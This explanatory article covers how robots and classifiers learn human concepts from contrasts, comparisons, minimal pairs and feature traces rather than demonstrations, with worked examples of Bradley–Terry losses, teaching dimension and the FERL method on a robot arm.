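# Teaching concepts to machines by contrast and by order instead of by demonstration

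## What do demonstrations leave unsaid about a concept?

Concept teaching is the part of machine learning in which a person teaches a machine a property that people can recognise, such as whether a mug is upright, a film review is favourable, or a robot arm is too close to a laptop. The person usually supplies finished examples, either by performing a task while the machine records it or by sorting cases into classes. Other methods supply differences, such as a sequence along which the property fades, two cases that differ in one respect, or an order from worse to better. Robotics, computer vision and language processing all use some version of these methods, largely because finished examples leave much about a concept unspecified.

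A concept is a property of this kind, modelled as a function that takes in a situation and returns a value or a class. Many human concepts are matters of degree. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, observe that a robot can "barely" complete a task, for instance by setting an object at the very edge of a table. A label is the value or class that a person assigns to one case, such as "favourable" or "too close". A feature is a concept used as one numerical input to a larger calculation. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave a simulated robot arm four features: horizontal distance to a laptop, horizontal distance to a person, height above the table, and the uprightness of a coffee cup.

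A demonstration is a complete example of the desired behaviour, which the teacher performs for the learner. In that simulation each recorded path had 21 points with 109 numbers at each point, so the learner received 2,289 numbers and no note about which of them mattered. A reward function, finally, scores states or whole behaviours by how much the person wants them. In its simplest form it adds up the features of a path $\tau$, each multiplied by a weight:

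$$R(\tau) = \theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \theta_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\theta_i$ is its weight. A weight of zero means that the person does not care about the feature.

### Copying the action or inferring the aim

Imitation learning fits a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, so that the learner's actions match the teacher's. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour, and the robot then plans its own behaviour to score well on that reward. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between them. Imitation needs no assumption about how people turn their wishes into actions, but it reproduces the teacher's mistakes and performs poorly when conditions change. A learned reward can carry over to new situations because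 it captures the reason for the behaviour, but learning it requires such an assumption and a lot of data.

That assumption causes much of the trouble below. There is trouble even without it, though, when the teacher is perfect.

### One path around a laptop

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a person who wants a robot arm to keep a mug away from a laptop, in case it spills. Suppose the laptop lies on the straight line between the start and the goal. The person takes hold of the arm and guides it, mug upright, in an arc to the left. Several rewards give that path a top score:

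- Distance from the laptop earns points.
- An upright mug earns points, and the route makes no difference.
- Curved paths earn points.
- Closeness to the person earns points, since the person happens to be standing on the left.

Bobu and Wiggert's team suggest the upright mug and the taste for curves as rival explanations. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) add closeness to the person and mixtures of several motives. They simulated a mug-carrying task with five features, each of which a person might want more of, want less of, or ignore. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which nothing matters, and a single arc is consistent with many of them.

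The candidate rewards can lead to different behavior when the scene changes. Suppose someone moves the laptop to the left, directly under the old arc. A robot rewarded for avoiding the laptop now takes the straight line. A robot rewarded for curved paths or for staying close to the person may still swing left and carry the coffee over the keyboard. A robot rewarded for keeping the mug upright could take either route.

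More demonstrations in the original scene do little to prevent this. Let $R_1$ be the laptop reward and $R_2$ the reward for curves, and suppose the person repeats the same path $n$ times. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two rewards after the demonstrations $D$ are

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \left(\frac{P(\tau \mid R_1)}{P(\tau \mid R_2)}\right)^n$$

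If both rewards make the arc equally likely, the bracket equals 1, even after a thousand repetitions. Repetition does weaken some candidates. The upright-mug reward scores the arc and the straight line alike, so a long run of arcs counts against uprightness as the only motive, but not against the possibility that the person cares about both uprightness and curves. A demonstration with the laptop somewhere else would help, but the teacher has to think of giving one.

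Teachers often don't say which of the features shared by their demonstrations matter to the task. Chao and Cakmak's team had five people teach a humanoid robot to put green tea bags on the right side of a table. Every teacher began with tea bags on the left, because those on the right were already in place. All 35 usable demonstrations therefore had the same starting side, and the robot adopted "on the left side of the table" as a condition of the task, although no teacher had mentioned it.

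A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, the reward is constant everywhere and all paths are equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the weights changes no decision. The standard remedies for the rest are rules for choosing among the possible rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists two. Maximum margin selects the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives, and maximum entropy selects the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations. Both are reasonable ways to break a tie, but neither adds evidence about what the person wanted.

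In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They also showed that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine it, if the demonstrator's choices include a certain kind of randomness.

### What matters, how much, and how well

Even if the teacher moves the laptop around, the demonstrations still combine information about which features matter, how they trade off against each other, and how skilfully the teacher pursued them.

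Even when the robot knows which features matter, a demonstration leaves open how to trade them off. Suppose a person wants a short route that stays away from the laptop, and chooses an arc that is 20 centimetres longer than the straight line but passes 30 centimetres further from the laptop. If each centimetre of route subtracts one point and each centimetre of clearance adds $w$ points, this choice shows that $30w > 20$, so $w$ is more than about 0.67, but it could be 0.7 or 70. At 0.7, the robot will take the straight line as soon as the detour gets a little longer, while at 70 it will go round by the far wall. The trade-off may also change with circumstances, and a demonstration with an empty mug doesn't show how much more room a full one needs.

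A person's skill is harder to separate from their preferences. If they move the mug within 10 centimetres of the laptop, they may not mind it being that close, or they may mind and have been clumsy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It splits a person into a reward, which represents what they want, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions, lapses and biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The same behaviour could therefore come from a person who wants nothing and acts this way regardless, or from one who wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst action.

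Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favours these silly accounts, because they need hardly more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Watching the person in many more environments does not necessarily help. This result holds for a learner that assumes nothing about people, but all practical systems make some assumptions. Most assume that people choose better paths more often than worse ones, with random errors. Because people's errors are often systematic, this assumption can lead a system to infer the wrong reward.

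Merker and colleagues work with a milder and more practical version. They give each feature its own skill or attention level $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a path is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Demonstrations depend only on the product of a feature's importance, $\theta_i$, and the teacher's attention to it, $\beta_i$. When $\beta_i$ is near zero, any value of $\theta_i$ fits the data equally well. A person who is busy keeping a cup level and avoiding obstacles may let the distance to the laptop vary at random, and the robot can't tell whether they care about that distance.

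Their study with a real robot arm suggests that such inattention is ordinary, and that people who know what they want do not reliably show it until something directs their attention. Twelve participants heard all four goals of a mug-carrying task at the start and again before each condition, so none of them could have thought the laptop irrelevant. The researchers combined each participant's new demonstrations with a fixed initial set that had neglected one feature. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations and improved by 0.021 when it first named the neglected feature. These are small effects in a small group, and when the robot named the feature, the calculation also gave the new demonstrations extra weight on it.

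### Showing the difference instead

A teacher can describe the concept in words, but descriptions leave things out too. Hwang and colleagues point out that "stay away" does not specify what to stay away from, and even "stay away from the laptop" does not specify how far. A teacher can also show how the concept varies instead of demonstrating the finished behaviour.

An ordinal signal shows the learner which of two or more cases has more of something, but not how much. A cook who tastes two soups and says the left one is saltier gives an ordinal signal without measuring the salt. A contrastive signal is a set of cases chosen so that their difference shows what matters. A language teacher who says "ship" and then "sheep" changes only the vowel, so the pupil knows to listen for it. A signal can be both ordinal and contrastive, as when a person says which of two states has the fuller mug and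 the states are otherwise identical.

The table sets out six signals of this family.

| Signal | What the teacher does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature trace | Starts the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away | A sequence of states along which "closeness to the laptop" decreases |
| Feature comparison | Looks at two states and picks the one that better respects a named feature, or calls them equal | An order for that single feature, or an equivalence label (same amount in both) |
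| Similarity judgement | Watches three paths and picks the two most alike | The information that these two belong closer together than either does to the third |
| Ranking | Puts several complete attempts in order from worst to best | An order over whole behaviours, with no distances between the ranks |
| Minimal pair | Presents two cases that differ as little as possible and have different labels | Two labelled cases and a short list of differences that could explain the change of label |
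| Counterfactual edit | Changes an existing example just enough to make a different label correct, say "a gripping film" to "a tedious film" | The original and the edited version, which together form a minimal pair |

These signals address different gaps. Feature traces, which Bobu and Wiggert's team introduced, isolate one feature and leave its weight for later. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses feature comparisons to isolate the effect of circumstances. For example, a person might judge that an empty mug near the laptop respects "laptop distance" better than a full one. The equivalence label is useful here because when the stove is off, every distance from it is equally safe, and the robot needs to learn that the feature has stopped mattering. *SIRL* (2023) uses similarity judgements, which don't require anyone to name a feature. A ranking is closer to a demonstration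 because it covers whole behaviours and so still mixes features with their trade-offs, although the teacher no longer has to be good at the task.

### Winston's near misses

Teaching by contrast goes back at least to Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). His program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches", and compared the network with its current description of the concept. Minsky and Papert (1971) go through a four-scene lesson in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

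The teacher begins with two upright blocks and a brick lying across them, and calls this an arch. The program stores the whole description, with no indication of which parts are essential. In the next scene the uprights touch, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The main difference is the contact, so the program marks contact as forbidden. In the third scene the uprights do not support the top brick. The teacher says that this is not an arch either, and the program marks support as required. Last, the teacher replaces the top brick with a wedge and calls the result an arch. The program then allows any prism on top, because "prism" is the smallest class it has that contains both bricks and wedges. After these four examples, it describes an arch as a prism resting on two uprights that do not touch.

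Winston called the two negative scenes "near misses", meaning cases that fail to be an arch but barely differ from one. Their closeness to an arch lets the program identify which difference matters. It could not do this with a heap of blocks, which differs from an arch in a dozen ways. In a lecture at MIT forty years later, Winston stressed that the program learns something definite from each example, whereas other methods need thousands of samples.

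Minsky and Papert acknowledged that this economy had drawbacks. The program started with the relations it needed and with priorities that ranked support and contact above colour. What it learned depended heavily on the teacher's choice and order of examples, and a bad order could mislead it so badly that the lesson had to start again. Later work automated part of the teacher's job. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes ALIGN, a program that searches its stored examples for near misses. On hand-drawn sketches and maps from a strategy game, it did better than a version of the method that generalised without near misses.

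## How does a comparison or a minimal pair become a training signal?

Winston's program recorded a near miss by marking a relation as required or forbidden. Most current learners instead represent a concept as a score, which a weighted sum or a neural network computes from the situation. To learn from a teacher's contrast, they have to adjust their parameters, the numbers that determine how the score is computed. A loss measures how much the scores disagree with the teacher, and training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce it.

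### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual loss for comparisons comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have since used to rank sports teams. Each case has a score $s$, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the teacher will put A above B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two items have equal scores, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scored item to 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. Suppose the concept is closeness to a laptop, and the learner currently gives arm position A a score of 2 and position B a score of 1. The model then gives a probability of 0.73 that the teacher will call A closer. If the teacher does so, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$.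 If the teacher picks B, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The algorithm adds up these losses over all the comparisons, and the scores with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the teacher's answers most probable.

The slope of the loss determines each training step. Let $y$ be 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 if the teacher chose B, let $p$ be the model's probability for A, and let $\eta$ be the step size. One step changes the scores as follows:

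$$s_A \leftarrow s_A + \eta\,(y - p), \qquad s_B \leftarrow s_B - \eta\,(y - p)$$

With a step size of 1 and the answer "A", the scores move from 2 and 1 to 2.27 and 0.73. The probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.19. The answer "B" would have moved each score by 0.73 in the other direction, to 1.27 and 1.73, reversing their order. Scores move more when the answer is less expected, but no single answer can move a score by more than the step size $\eta$. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* that this limit makes the loss more robust to wrong labels than a squared error, which grows much faster as the gap widens in the wrong direction.

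In a sports league every team can have its own score, because every team plays many matches. The same holds for public contests between chatbots. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. When people compare individual answers or robot positions, each case typically appears in one comparison, and the learner must also score cases that nobody has compared. It therefore computes the score from features. If the score is a weighted sum, the training step becomes

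$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(y - p)\,\big[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)\big]$$

The bracket is zero for every feature that A and B share, so a comparison changes only the weights of the features on which they differ. This is the numerical counterpart of Winston's near miss. RankNet, a system by Burges and colleagues, does something similar with a neural network. It runs both cases through the same network and subtracts the slope for one from the slope for the other. Shared features no longer cancel exactly, however, because a network may process the same feature differently depending on which other features are present.

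When A and B differ in several features, training moves the weights on all of them, including features the teacher did not care about. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forager who chooses one mushroom over another. From the choice alone, a learner cannot tell whether colour, shape or weight decided it. One of the paper's remedies is to ask about each feature separately and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to those answers as well. Another is to ask which features mattered, then create a second comparison with the other features swapped.

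Suppose the forager prefers a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2), and says that only the first feature, perhaps poison content, mattered. The algorithm adds a comparison with the second feature's values swapped, so that (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If both weights start at zero, each comparison lowers the first weight by $5\eta$, while the two changes to the second weight, $-0.5\eta$ and $+0.5\eta$, cancel. The method depends on people naming every feature that matters to them, because it treats any they forget to mention as irrelevant to that choice.

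### What the order leaves open

Adding 5 to both scores in the laptop example changes them to 7 and 6, but the gap is still 1, so the probability remains 0.73 and the loss 0.31. No number of comparisons can determine the zero point, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

Scores are comparable only where comparisons link them. If a teacher compares kitchen scenes only with each other and office scenes only with each other, the learner could add 100 to every office score without changing the loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the exact condition for a fixed set of items, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. An item that wins all its comparisons breaks this condition. Raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks AI programming agents' attempts at a task, adds a penalty on large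 scores to its loss and re-centres the scores after every round.

Order also doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be. The scores 0, 1 and 2 put three cases in the same order as 0, 1 and 100, and any other increasing transformation preserves that order too. Sun and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the scores are used only to pick the best of several answers. If the spacing matters, it has to come from something other than the order, and in the Bradley–Terry model it comes from the teacher's errors.

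If a teacher judges the same pairs many times and puts A above B in 73 per cent of trials and B above C in 88 per cent, the formula converts these rates into gaps of 1 and 2. A teacher who never erred would produce 100 per cent for both pairs, so the learner could not tell which gap was larger. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information about a reward than perfect comparisons do. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

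Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise follows a logistic curve, while the older Thurstone model assumes a Gaussian one. The gap for a 99.9 per cent win rate is 6.9 times the gap for a 73 per cent win rate under Bradley–Terry, and 5.0 times under Thurstone. The noise can also have different sources. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each person judges consistently, with a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which person answers. A gap of 1 then means that 73 per cent of people prefer A, which is little evidence of how strongly any of them prefer it.

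Where the model holds, a few such rates determine many others. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and A should beat C with probability 0.69. Burges and colleagues prove that the probabilities for neighbouring pairs in a list determine all the others, so for 100 cases, 99 probabilities would fix all 4,950. But a probability requires repeated judgements, and most teachers judge a pair once. With a single, consistent answer per pair, the spacing depends largely on the penalty on large scores, when training stops and which functions the network fits easily, none of which reflects a judgement by the teacher.

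### Ties, end values and sums

An equivalence label, by which the teacher declares two cases equal, fits into the same loss with a target of $y = 0.5$:

$$L = -\,y \ln p - (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

If the teacher calls A and B equal when their scores are 2 and 1, a step of size 1 moves the scores to 1.77 and 1.23. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, but even then it is 0.69, so some remaining loss on ties doesn't mean that training has failed.

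Unlike an ordinary comparison, a tie has a meaning that does not depend on the noise model, since a probability of 0.5 implies a score gap of zero under both the logistic and the Gaussian curve. Ties can therefore align separate scales. Suppose a teacher moves a robot arm away from the laptop once to the left and once to the right, and the learner receives only the order within each movement. The scores might run from 10 down to 8 on the left and from 3 down to 0 on the right. Tying the two starting points to each other, and likewise the two end points, gives both movements the same top and bottom scores. Bobu and colleagues build this assumption into their training on feature traces. They also let the teacher give the value at either end of a trace as a percentage, for example when the trace begins where the feature is only half present.

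Setting the lowest value at 0 and the highest at 1 fixes the zero point and the unit, but the values in between can still vary unless the teacher states some of them or declares more ties. In the switched-off stove example from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, ties flatten the scale between the distances that the teacher calls equal. In an artificial ranking task, Burges and colleagues found that their network ordered about 69 per cent of test pairs correctly with or without ties. But they measured only correct order, which would not show whether ties improved the spacing between values.

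The spacing between a feature's values matters once a reward adds several features together. Suppose a robot can pass the laptop at three distances, and a wider detour takes longer. The table compares two versions of the clearance feature with the same order and end values.

| Route | Cost of detour | Clearance, evenly spaced | Total | Clearance, levelling off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
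| Middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| Far | 0.8 | 1 | **0.2** | 1 | 0.2 |

The robot takes the far route with the first version and the middle route with the second. If the teacher had only ordered the three distances, that ordering would not have favored either version.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the same problem with two learned scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. From each answer's score they subtract the score of a reference answer, which for harmlessness can be a stock refusal. This removes the free constant. If one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another does so with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second, their Bradley–Terry scores both sum to 4.39. The second answer's excellent score on one property makes up for its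 mediocre score on the other.

Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the first answer then scores 0.81 against 0.45. In their experiments, language models trained on the transformed sum improved more on helpfulness and harmlessness together than models trained on the raw sum. The transformation suits a person who wants an answer to be both helpful and harmless, and it assumes that people judge the two qualities independently. Someone willing to accept less of one quality for more of the other would need a different transformation.

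### Two cases around a boundary

A minimal pair has labels instead of an order, and it is especially useful for locating a boundary. Suppose a laptop sits at the left end of a one-metre shelf, and a mug is "too close" up to 30 centimetres from that end and "fine" beyond that. The learner knows there is a single boundary but not where it is.

If someone labels randomly chosen mug positions, the boundary must lie between the furthest position labelled "too close" and the nearest labelled "fine". With $n$ labels that interval is on the order of $1/n$ of the shelf, so finding the boundary to the nearest millimetre takes about 1,000 labels, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) calculate for the same problem in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the interval each time and needs about ten labels, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes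 as an exponential speedup over labelling random positions. A teacher who knows the boundary needs two cases, "too close" at 29.95 centimetres and "fine" at 30.05. For ten times the precision, the random method needs about 10,000 labels and the halving method about 14, while the teacher still needs two.

The general measure is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define as the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to single out any concept in a class $C$, in the worst case:

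$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ contains every set of examples that is consistent with $c$ and with no other concept in the class. The examples must work for any learner that respects the labels, which rules out secret codes between teacher and learner. If the mug can stand only at whole centimetres, two neighbouring positions with different labels identify the boundary exactly. On a continuous shelf, no finite set of examples can identify the boundary exactly, but two positions with different labels show that it lies between them.

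Some concepts take many more examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns also describe a class in which one concept accepts every case and each of the others rejects exactly one. If a shelf has 100 positions and all are safe, a learner that thinks any one of them might be the only exception must see all 100, because there is no boundary between safe and unsafe positions for a pair of examples to mark.

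The count also depends on how the learner chooses among the remaining possibilities. Liu and Zhu, in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), consider learners that settle on one answer. A support vector machine puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes, which on a line is the midpoint between the nearest examples of each. Mugs at 20 and 40 centimetres would therefore teach it the 30-centimetre rule just as well as two mugs a millimetre apart. But if the teacher is wrong about how the learner chooses, the learner can reach the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a single data point teaches the value 1 to a learner that shrinks its estimates by a known amount, but 2/3 to a learner that shrinks them more strongly.

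The teacher must also know where the boundary is, and may not think to show cases next to it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the machine could explain the method with an unrelated example, such as teaching a threshold of 0.3 by showing a negative case at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

### One pair, one direction

On a line there is only one way to cross the boundary, but with more features, a pair gives information only about the direction in which its members differ. Goldman and Kearns work this out for rules that require several yes-or-no conditions at once. The table applies their five-variable example to a robot that carries a mug. The true rule is that carrying is safe if no laptop is below, the mug is upright and the grip is closed. The window and the light are irrelevant.

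| Laptop below | Mug upright | Window open | Light on | Grip closed | Label | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | yes | safe | 32 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | safe | 8 |
| **yes** | yes | no | no | yes | unsafe | 4 |
| no | **no** | no | no | yes | unsafe | 2 |
| no | yes | no | no | **no** | unsafe | 1 |

A rule can require "yes" or "no" for each of the five conditions, or leave the condition out, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules at the start. The second row changes both irrelevant conditions but keeps the label, which shows that the rule depends on neither. Each unsafe case forms a minimal pair with the first row and proves that the one condition they differ in is necessary. With only the first and third rows, 16 rules would have remained, including "safe whenever no laptop is below", which would let the robot carry the mug upside down.

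Goldman and Kearns prove that no shorter lesson suffices. A rule with $r$ relevant conditions, and at least one irrelevant one, needs $r + 2$ examples, of which $r$ are negative. A box in $d$ dimensions, such as a permitted zone for a robot's hand, needs two opposite corners and one point just outside each face, which makes $2 + 2d$ examples, or eight in three dimensions. These numbers are small, but they apply only when the learner already knows the form of the rule. If safety could depend on whether the window and the light were in the same state, the second row would no longer prove them irrelevant.

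The same limit applies when features vary continuously. Suppose the safe distance from the laptop is 10 centimetres for an empty mug and rises steadily to 30 for a full one. A teacher takes a half-full mug and labels 19 centimetres "too close" and 21 "fine". A support vector machine trained only on this pair places the boundary at 20 centimetres for every mug, so it wrongly accepts a full one at 25. A second pair with a full mug, at 29 and 31 centimetres, would correct most of the error. Zhu and colleagues show that one pair can teach such a learner a flat boundary in any number of dimensions if the line between the two examples crosses the boundary at a right angle and at its own midpoint. To construct that pair, the teacher would have to change distance and fullness together in the right proportion, which requires knowing the relative weights that the learner is supposed to learn.

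The training step for a text classifier has the same property. Suppose the classifier adds up a weight for each word, and the teacher labels "a gripping film" favourable and "a tedious film" unfavourable. If the classifier is undecided about both, the two steps cancel for "a" and "film", and only the weights for "gripping" and "tedious" change. If it already leans towards one label, the steps for the shared words cancel only partly. The Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the statement that the first phrase is more favourable than the second, cancels the shared words completely. Neither method changes the weight of "predictable", which is in neither phrase, and a classifier trained on many pairs that differ only in the same few words may come to rely on those words alone.

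## How does a feature trace teach a robot a new concept?

A robot that avoids laptops needs a value for every position its arm can reach, and pairs of cases around a boundary supply these values slowly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace, which covers a whole range of values in one movement. In this method, called FERL, the robot first learns the feature from traces, then learns from other input how much the feature should count. In 2022 Bobu and colleagues extended FERL to robots that start with no features.

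### Giving a trace

To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable, as the robot records the states along the way. The person repeats this in several directions and from several heights because, as Bobu and colleagues remark, giving the same trace ten times would be no different from giving it once. To teach that a cup should stay upright, the person starts with the hand upside down and turns it until it points up.

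The robot could instead ask the person to score arm positions with numbers, but it would need a very large set of scores, and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. A trace requires less precision, although the person still has to judge one distance. Someone who wants 30 centimetres of clearance, and doesn't care about having more, ends the trace at 30 centimetres.

FERL assumes that the feature's value never rises along a trace $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, so $\phi(s_i) \geq \phi(s_j)$ whenever $i < j$. It also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, unless the person says otherwise. Real traces meet these assumptions only roughly, because people's hands wobble and start off-centre, and the training loss allows for some error.

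### From ten movements to 4,740 pairs

A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, computes the feature from the robot's state. In the main experiments that state consisted of 27 numbers, the three coordinates of each of the arm's seven joints and of two objects. The program pairs every state in a trace with every later state and marks the earlier one as having more of the feature. It also ties the starting points of all traces to each other, and does the same for the end points. Both kinds of pair enter a Bradley–Terry loss:

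$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \ln P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tied}} \big[\ln P(s \succ s') + \ln P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

The first sum makes values fall along each trace, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, aligns the traces with each other.

A trace of 31 states, the average in the 2022 experiments, yields 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces yield 4,650, plus 45 ties between starts and 45 between ends. With so few ties, training could produce a feature whose value starts at a different level in each trace. Bobu and colleagues therefore entered every tie five times and set $\lambda$ to 10, which gives the 90 ties roughly the weight of 4,500 pairs.

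The person made only ten movements to produce the 4,650 ordered pairs, so the amount of independent evidence is closer to ten than to 4,650. Within each trace, the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply all 465 pairs, and a single wrong turn of the hand can corrupt many pairs at once.

The redundant pairs do affect training, though. Suppose each state had its own score and all the scores started equal. With only neighbouring pairs, the first training step would raise the first state's score, lower the last state's and leave the 29 in between unchanged, since each of those states wins one comparison and loses one. With all 465 pairs, the first state wins 30 comparisons, the second wins 29 and loses one, and so on down the trace, so the first step would space the scores evenly from highest to lowest.

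The ramp changes by the same amount from each recorded state to the next, though the distance in centimetres between states may vary. If the program records at regular time intervals, a hand that lingers near the laptop produces more states there, which stretches that part of the scale. The order of the states does not set the spacing between their values, so some of that spacing comes from the pace of the movement, which the person may not have meant as information.

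For some features, no path runs steadily from the highest value to the lowest. One test feature had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value in the gap between them. A trace that begins in the gap therefore starts partway down the scale, so the person gives a percentage for the starting state. At 50 per cent, the program adds half of the feature's range to that state's score before tying it to the other starting points. The tie then pulls the state towards the middle of the scale instead of the top. In the 2021 version, the person gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a percentage.

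### How the robot notices that a feature is missing

A person can teach features before the robot starts work, or the robot can ask for them when a correction makes no sense in terms of the features it has. Suppose it knows only the height of its hand and the tilt of the cup, and is carrying coffee over the laptop when the person pushes the arm sideways. The robot works out the path that would follow from the push. It then calculates the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence in its features is

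$$\hat{\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert a^* \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the person's push and $a^*$ is the efficient one. If the sideways push changes neither height nor tilt, the most efficient way to get the same result is not to push at all. The difference is then large and the confidence low. Had the person pushed the arm straight down, most of the effort would have gone into changing the height. The two pushes would have been similar, and the robot would simply have adjusted the weight on height. In the experiments the robot stopped and asked for traces when its confidence fell below 0.1. A clumsy push also lowers the confidence, so the robot may sometimes ask for a feature that it doesn't need.

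Once it has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it could not explain. It compares the feature's total along the path it had planned, $\tau$, with the total along the corrected path, $\tau_H$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi_{\text{new}}(\tau_H) - \Phi_{\text{new}}(\tau)\big]$$

If closeness to the laptop totals 4 along the planned path and 1 along the corrected one, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to −0.3. Closeness now lowers a path's score, and the robot plans a new path. Bobu and colleagues leave the other weights unchanged because people in earlier work found it easier to correct one feature at a time.

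The robot needs the push as well as the trace, because the trace defines closeness to the laptop but doesn't show whether the person wants more or less of it. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes feature traces as a "purely supplementary" form of feedback. When the robot starts with no features, the person teaches each one with its own set of traces and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot infers the weights using inverse reinforcement learning.

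### Six features on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the first half of the method on a robot arm with seven joints. Someone familiar with the algorithm taught the arm six features.

| Feature | What it measures | How the traces run |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
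| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Personal space | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front as to the side | From in front of the person outwards, further in front than sideways |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | Several kinds, some with stated percentages |

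The teacher gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces and compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for good results on the table and laptop features. With ten, the learned features closely resembled the true ones, except for the two-object feature, where the network learned the general shape but missed the finer structure.

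The researchers measured errors in the values, not only in their order, so these results suggest that the spacing between values was also roughly right. The choice of features may have helped. All except the coffee feature change in direct proportion to some distance, at least up to a cut-off, so evenly spread scores along a steady movement suit them. A feature that rises quickly and then gradually levels off would have been a harder test.

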